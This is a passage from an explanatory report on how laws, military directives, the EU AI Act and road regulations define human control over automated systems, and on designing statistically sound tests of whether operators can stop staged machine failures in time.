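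The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This makes an operator's awareness legally relevant, but it also creates an awkward incentive, because a commander who kept supervisors uninformed would have to cancel fewer attacks. The duty of constant care should rule that out, but a court would have to decide how closely operators must watch.

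As Pakistan pointed out, the two sides disagree about whether the duty is only to act with care or to keep the capacity to act. A commander who plans diligently has met the first duty, "whatever the system was capable of doing", but diligence is not enough to meet the second. In the drone case, the second duty would require a working cancel key and enough time to use it. It would probably also require someone aware enough to know when to press the key, although Pakistan did not go that far.

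The ICRC's position lies between Sharkey's and Israel's. It told the meeting that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It called the proposed measures a minimum and pointed out that they set no numerical thresholds, not even a maximum area or duration. Canada and Israel treated the same measures as options to choose from according to the circumstances. According to the United Nations transcript of the later preparatory meeting, Russia described human control as important but wanted each state to decide its form.

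The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a weapon reaches it, but a tank is still a military object. Such a rule therefore reduces how much an operator has to know about changing circumstances. It would not have protected the pipe truck, because the drones were already searching only for missile launchers and the software mistook the truck for one.

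### The review conference

After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but under the consensus rule any party can block a decision. At the parties' review conference in November, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

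The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. By then it counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to one. The elements the experts agreed in September are not currently binding, and the experts could still restore the requirement that people understand the weapon.

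### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the term "meaningful human control", which DiNapoli (2026) argues for in *The End of the Loop*. It also does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate or how to measure it.

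More specifically, it requires an interface that is readily understandable to trained operators, gives clear feedback on the system's status and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. The department must also train operators and test weapons realistically.

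These provisions address several known causes of lost awareness. A display that hid the software's 58 percent probability might well count as poor feedback, although a lawyer could argue that the directive requires feedback only on the system's status, not on its confidence in each label. The directive also defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. This standard concerns what the operator is able to do, and it would be much more demanding if officials had to show how often operators actually intervene in time.

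### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes a more detailed list of what a supervisor needs, but it excludes systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 covers high-risk AI, which includes some systems for managing power and water supplies. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

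- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output correspond to comprehension, and detecting unexpected behaviour begins with perception. Article 14 does not list projection separately. Because the article concerns what people are able to do, a provider with a good design could comply even if a particular supervisor paid no attention. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

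Operators can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it, as the crashes among Volvo's trained drivers suggest. A warning about over-reliance in the training material might satisfy this part of Article 14 without changing what operators do.

For remote biometric identification systems, such as live face recognition, the Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second check helps less when both people tend to make the same mistakes. If each person misses 30 percent of false matches, both will miss 9 percent when their errors are unrelated, but up to 30 percent when they rely on the same confidence score.

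None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as managing power supplies, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cars come under separate vehicle rules.

### Gaze and hands as legal evidence

Road rules do set thresholds for the person in charge, although none of them is a threshold for SA.

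| Rule | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 79, for cars that help to steer | Hands on the wheel | Visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands, sound after at most 30 |
| EU Regulation 2023/2590, on distraction warnings | Direction of gaze | Warning after 3.5 seconds of looking low in the car at 50 km/h or more |
| UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 lane keeping | Signs that the driver is available | At least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds |

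Under the rule on steering, the car must switch off its assistance at most 30 seconds after the warning sound starts, so a driver could keep their hands off the wheel for a minute. The Volvo experiments showed that even perfect compliance is weak evidence that a driver will act. A newer rule, UN Regulation No. 171, requires the car to monitor both hands and gaze, but the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes show how a gaze monitor can fail too.

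The European distraction rule would have had mixed results in the American crashes. In Tempe, the operator looked down six seconds before impact, so a 3.5-second timer would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The car needed about two seconds to stop, which would have left her half a second to react and brake. In San Antonio, none of the driver's glances at the screen in the last five seconds lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, so the timer would not have sounded. In Philadelphia, the driver seems to have held her phone near the top of the wheel, which may have been too high for the rule to count as looking down.

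The rule for Level 3 cars reasonably requires the least awareness, because the driver is allowed to do something else while the car drives. The car only has to detect that the driver is awake and able to respond. A driver watching a film will blink and move their head, and so will count as available while knowing nothing about the traffic. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. That is twice as long as the warning in several of the takeover experiments, but the distraction from a text message can last longer than ten seconds, so even an available driver might take control before they understand the traffic.

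## Testing whether operators can keep control

A driver can satisfy the rule for Level 3 cars by blinking and moving their head. An evaluator who wants better evidence can make the machine fail and see whether the person stops it in time. The evaluator can also use the measures of awareness described so far during the test to help explain its results.

### Building the test

The evaluator starts by choosing which failures to test, ideally from logs of the software's past mistakes and from accidents with similar machines. For the drones, the list might include a pipe labelled as a launcher, a launcher with no label and a drone that stops responding. An operator who catches false labels may still be bad at noticing missing ones, so the test needs several examples of each. It also needs real launchers with correct labels, because otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by cancelling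 everything.

Before testing anyone, the evaluator should work out how much time each failure leaves the operator to intervene. The false label allows 90 seconds, but if a cancel command takes four seconds to reach the drone, the operator has 86. If a senior officer must approve the cancellation, that officer should take part in the test and be as busy as usual.

The evaluator should measure awareness before the failure. They could freeze the run ten minutes earlier and ask about things that change slowly, such as which loads the software mislabels, mixing in questions about fuel and position. The answers can't show what the operator knows when the false label appears, but an eye tracker can at least record where the operator looks from then on. Here is an invented record of one run.

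| Seconds after the false label | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label appears in the third window |
| 22 | The operator first looks at it |
| 41 | The operator zooms in on the load |
| 63 | The operator presses the cancel key |
| 67 | The drone receives the command |
| 90 | The coordinates would have gone out |

The intervention worked with 23 seconds to spare. The operator took up to 22 seconds to notice the label and another 41 to understand the problem, decide and act. The zoom suggests when the operator began to doubt the label, but nothing in the record shows when they decided to act, so it is safer to report understanding and deciding as one interval.

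When an operator misses the deadline for cancelling, the simulation should keep running without indicating that the deadline has passed. Testers can then see whether the operator cancels late, for example at 95 seconds, or never cancels, because the two problems call for different help.

### What existing protocols measure

Operational testing is the last trial of US military equipment before the services use it widely. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, say that testers measure situational awareness inconsistently, mostly with questionnaires and rarely with objective measures. For equipment meant to improve awareness, they recommend using objective measures and comparing the equipment with the system it replaces. Pausing a realistic exercise to ask probe questions would disrupt it, so they suggest asking them in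 a simulator or in a separate field excursion of less than a day, possibly with only some of the participants.

Comparing old and new equipment shows whether awareness has improved, but operators may be unable to stop a failure with either. An excursion separate from the main exercise measures what operators know on a different day and under different pressures.

Green and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no extra questions. Commanders already give their units lists of facts to report, called essential elements of information. Testers could calculate what percentage of the known items a unit reported, how many reports were correct and how long they took. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this measure. It would suit a person who searches the video for vehicles, but it would suit the drone supervisor less well because the software could write most of the reports.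 An operator who forwarded a correct label without looking at it would get full marks.

NATO's work on human control covers more than awareness. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, build on four years of work by a NATO research group, whose full report came out in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The group describes control as the ability to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence an AI system's effects. An earlier NATO team divided it into six dimensions:

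- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and intervene
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

Probes can measure the last three, and a staged failure tests whether the operator has the time and means to intervene. The dimensions are matters of degree, and the paper sets no minimum for any of them. It also describes "nominal" control, in which a person is included mainly to satisfy a policy and has little influence. A staged failure is a good way to expose this, because a nominal supervisor will fail however well they prepare.

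Boardman and McNeish accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible. In those cases, evaluators should test the people who set the system's limits beforehand. An evaluator could give a commander a map, the software's error rate and an outdated traffic report, and see whether the commander asks for a newer report before choosing the search area.

*Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), from the European civil aviation project SafeTeam, helps people without human factors training choose metrics. It sorts metrics into ten categories, including team performance, trust, workload, vigilance and controllability, and lists the expertise, time and equipment each metric requires. SA has no category of its own. The guide's most useful advice for a staged failure is about properties that evaluators easily forget, including selectivity and temporal resolution.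 A selective measure of SA does not change when only workload does. Temporal resolution is the length of time a metric needs to produce a reading, so a metric that needs five minutes of data can't describe a ninety-second emergency.

### Attempts to measure meaningful human control directly

Some researchers have tried to measure meaningful human control itself. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues offer what they call a quantitative framework, built from earlier literature. A related paper, *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, quantifies how human behaviour is distributed across the levels of automation. That may help designers, but an examiner cannot use it to determine whether a particular driver has control. Calvert (2025) proposes operational principles and a general framework to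 bring together the many diverging ways of applying the concept.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, come closer to a test. In their scenario, robots make ordinary decisions and pass morally sensitive ones to a person. They propose measuring the person's SA and performance during simulations, collecting ratings, and then interviewing the person to find out the reasons for the outcome. The proposal is based on a discussion among five experts.

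The most developed test of whether operators can keep control is a driving experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported by George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a rural road while the car helped to steer. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation released the wheel when the driver applied enough force. Each person drove four trials in each mode, and in every trial the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, for a total of 192 staged failures.

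After each trial, drivers rated statements based on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed, including whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions. The team predicted 15 links between these ratings and measures of driving. The results supported only one of them, which was that drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed against each other more.

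Slower reactions also went with higher ratings of control, a significant link but in the wrong direction. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. If so, a test that relied on this rating would give drivers better scores for reacting late. The result could also be due to chance. With 15 statistical tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, and this one was 0.014. The link between pushing and feeling understood had a p-value of 0.001, which meets that standard.

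Drivers' ratings of feeling understood by the car can't establish Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' property, which requires people and machines to have compatible representations of each other. As George and colleagues point out, the car followed a recorded path and could not adapt to anyone. A driver who felt understood was therefore in a car whose fixed path happened to suit them.

The behavioural results are more useful. With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger safety margin, measured as the shortest time to collision. However, the team defined a reaction with shared steering as the moment the driver began to oppose the automation, and in the other mode as the moment the driver took over. This could explain part of the difference in reaction time, so the safety margin is the better evidence. The team left out a situational awareness questionnaire to spare the participants,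 so the experiment can't show whether better-informed drivers reacted sooner.

| Proposal | What it would measure | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues | SA, partly from routine reports | Earlier research on probes; none for the reports |
| Boardman and McNeish | Six dimensions of control | Conceptual work |
| SafeTeam | Ten aspects of working with automation | Earlier research on individual metrics |
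| Heikoop and colleagues | Human behaviour at each level of automation | Literature |
| Verhagen and colleagues | SA, performance, ratings and reasons | Discussion among 5 experts |
| George and colleagues | Feelings of control and driving behaviour | 24 drivers, 1 of 15 predicted links confirmed |

None of this evidence shows that a team that passes these tests will stop a real failure. A 2024 symposium summary from NATO's Science and Technology Organization calls for research to develop robust metrics for meaningful human control. Van Miltenburg and colleagues' call for distributed team metrics came from the same symposium.

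### How many failures a test needs

Suppose operators face 60 staged failures and stop every one. If the trials are independent, the highest miss rate still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of trials. For 60 trials that is 4.9 percent. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials.

| Failures staged | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as |
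|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

Whether a 5 percent miss rate is good enough depends on how often the machine fails. The software in the earlier example produced an average of 0.3 false labels a shift. Over 1,000 shifts, operators who missed 5 percent of those labels would let 15 sets of false coordinates go out.

Sixty trials are rarely independent. If 12 operators face five failures each, one careless operator can affect five results. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

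1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 60 trials are worth about 27, and a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of about 10 percent. A test with no misses gives no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to assume a value or test more people once each.

Certifying an individual operator is even harder. An operator would have to stop 59 failures in a row to show that they miss fewer than 5 percent, and most of those failures would no longer be a surprise.

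The same arithmetic helps set deadlines. With 59 independent response times, there is a 95 percent chance that the slowest is longer than the time within which 95 percent of all responses would be made. If the slowest operator took 110 seconds, a careful designer would allow at least that long, and the ninety-second budget would be too short.

Testing whether awareness scores predict success takes more people. If the true correlation is 0.26, a study needs about 114 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a two-tailed test, or 90 with a one-tailed test. Recording only success or failure loses information, so the study needs to be larger still. If 0.26 is the correlation with an underlying scale of performance and 90 percent of operators succeed, the correlation with the yes-or-no result falls to about 0.15, and the two-tailed test needs about 340 people. Recording how many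 seconds were left avoids much of this loss.

### How tests flatter operators

George and colleagues told drivers that the automation might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene. Each trial lasted about 103 seconds and included a failure. This design was reasonable for comparing two kinds of steering, but a driver who knows that the next failure is less than two minutes away is unlike a commuter whose car has worked well for a year.

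Frequent failures keep people alert, and they also change what a sensible person does with doubtful evidence. Suppose an operator can tell false labels from correct ones with a d′ of 2. If the operator wants to make as few errors as possible, the chance of catching a false label is

Φ(d′/2 − ln((1 − p)/p) / d′)

where p is the share of labels that are false and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. The rarer false labels are, the more evidence the operator should require before cancelling. When a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong cancellation, the operator should require less evidence, which means dividing (1 − p)/p by ten.

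| Share of labels that are false | Caught, if both errors are equally bad | Caught, if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 5% | 32% | 75% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |

The operator's ability is the same in every row. An operator who catches 98 percent of false labels in a test where half the labels are false might therefore catch only 44 percent on the job, without being tired or careless. Real operators don't calculate like this, and few would know the true rate, but people in the video experiments cited by the NTSB also missed many hazards when hazards were rare.

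Short sessions also make it easier for operators to do well, because attention has little time to slip in a twenty-minute test. The pipe truck appears after forty minutes. Volunteers are usually rested and curious, and they know they are being watched, so even the safety operator in Tempe would probably have passed such a test.

Probes can also prompt operators to look more closely at the next label. To measure this effect, the evaluator could question a randomly chosen half of the operators and compare their success rate with that of the others. But if probes raised the success rate from 70 to 85 percent, the study would need about 120 operators in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With fewer people, it is safer to take the success rate only from operators who were not questioned.

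Some features of tests make operators look worse than they are. The two Volvo drivers who deliberately let the car hit the bag might have steered around a person, and an unfamiliar simulator can slow people down. These errors may not cancel out the ones that make operators look better, because most of the errors in a test for a particular job may be in the operators' favor.

### What realistic rarity costs

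An evaluator who stages ten failures an hour can collect 60 results in six hours of operator time. If each operator faces a single surprise after two quiet hours, collecting 60 results takes 60 operators and 120 hours. Waiting for the drones' software to make 60 mistakes by itself would take 200 shifts, or 1,600 hours if a shift lasts eight hours. Showing a miss rate below 1 percent with single surprises would take 299 operators, more than many organisations have.

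A cheaper design gives each operator one unannounced failure late in a long session, then a series of announced ones. Suppose 30 operators stop 21 of 30 unannounced failures and 285 of 300 announced ones. The combined success rate is 93 percent, but the separate rates are 70 percent for unannounced failures and 95 percent for announced ones.

The 70 percent figure is the better guide to how operators would perform on a quiet shift, although with only 30 operators the true figure could be anywhere from about 51 to 85 percent. The announced trials show that operators have the skill and the equipment to intervene. The gap between the two figures suggests how much worse they perform when they aren't expecting trouble. More practice at pressing the cancel key probably wouldn't close that gap.

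An employer could also spread the testing over time by adding one simulated false label to a routine training shift every few weeks. Operators would know that such tests happen, but not when. This would gradually build a record of surprise failures and might keep people more alert between them. If it did, the results would remain valid only while the employer continued the tests.

Spending 120 hours of operator time on a test seems reasonable for a system that can kill people. It is harder to justify for software that can only delay a delivery. A shorter test with announced failures may be enough in that case, if the report states clearly that operators were expecting them.

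### Using the awareness score

Green and colleagues warn against inferring good awareness from good performance. It is just as risky to infer control from good awareness, because an awareness probe does not require the operator to act within a time limit. Evidence that operators can stop a false strike within ninety seconds should come from tests in which they stopped staged ones in that time.

The score may deserve more weight, because a test can cover only a few failures. An operator who has practised on failures involving pipe may be helpless when the software mislabels a crane. Questions about how the software works might show whether an operator would cope with a mistake that nobody thought to stage. That needs its own test, in which operators answer the questions and then face a kind of failure they have never seen. Until such a test succeeds, a high score is a reason to expect that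 an operator will handle new failures well, but operators should still be tested on some.

The score is most useful when an intervention fails, because it helps to show what needs fixing.

| What the records show | Likely problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never looked at the label | Attention | An alert for new labels, or fewer drones |
| The operator looked, but had said earlier that the software never mislabels pipe | Understanding of the software | Training on its past mistakes |
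| The operator zoomed in and doubted the label, but cancelled at 97 seconds | Time | A later transmission |
| The operator cancelled at 60 seconds, but the coordinates went out | Equipment or authority | A better link, or permission to cancel alone |

Without the awareness data, an employer might retrain all four operators, which would do little for the last two. Even with the data, the diagnosis is partly guesswork, because an operator who never looked at the label may have been busy with another drone or may have trusted the software so much that looking seemed pointless. Interviews like those Verhagen and colleagues propose could help distinguish these explanations, provided the interviewer asks before revealing what went wrong.

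The evaluator should examine successful interventions just as closely. An operator who cancels the pipe truck's label but wrongly believes that the third drone is still in its lane was probably lucky. The evaluator should count the run as a success, then test that operator again with a different failure.
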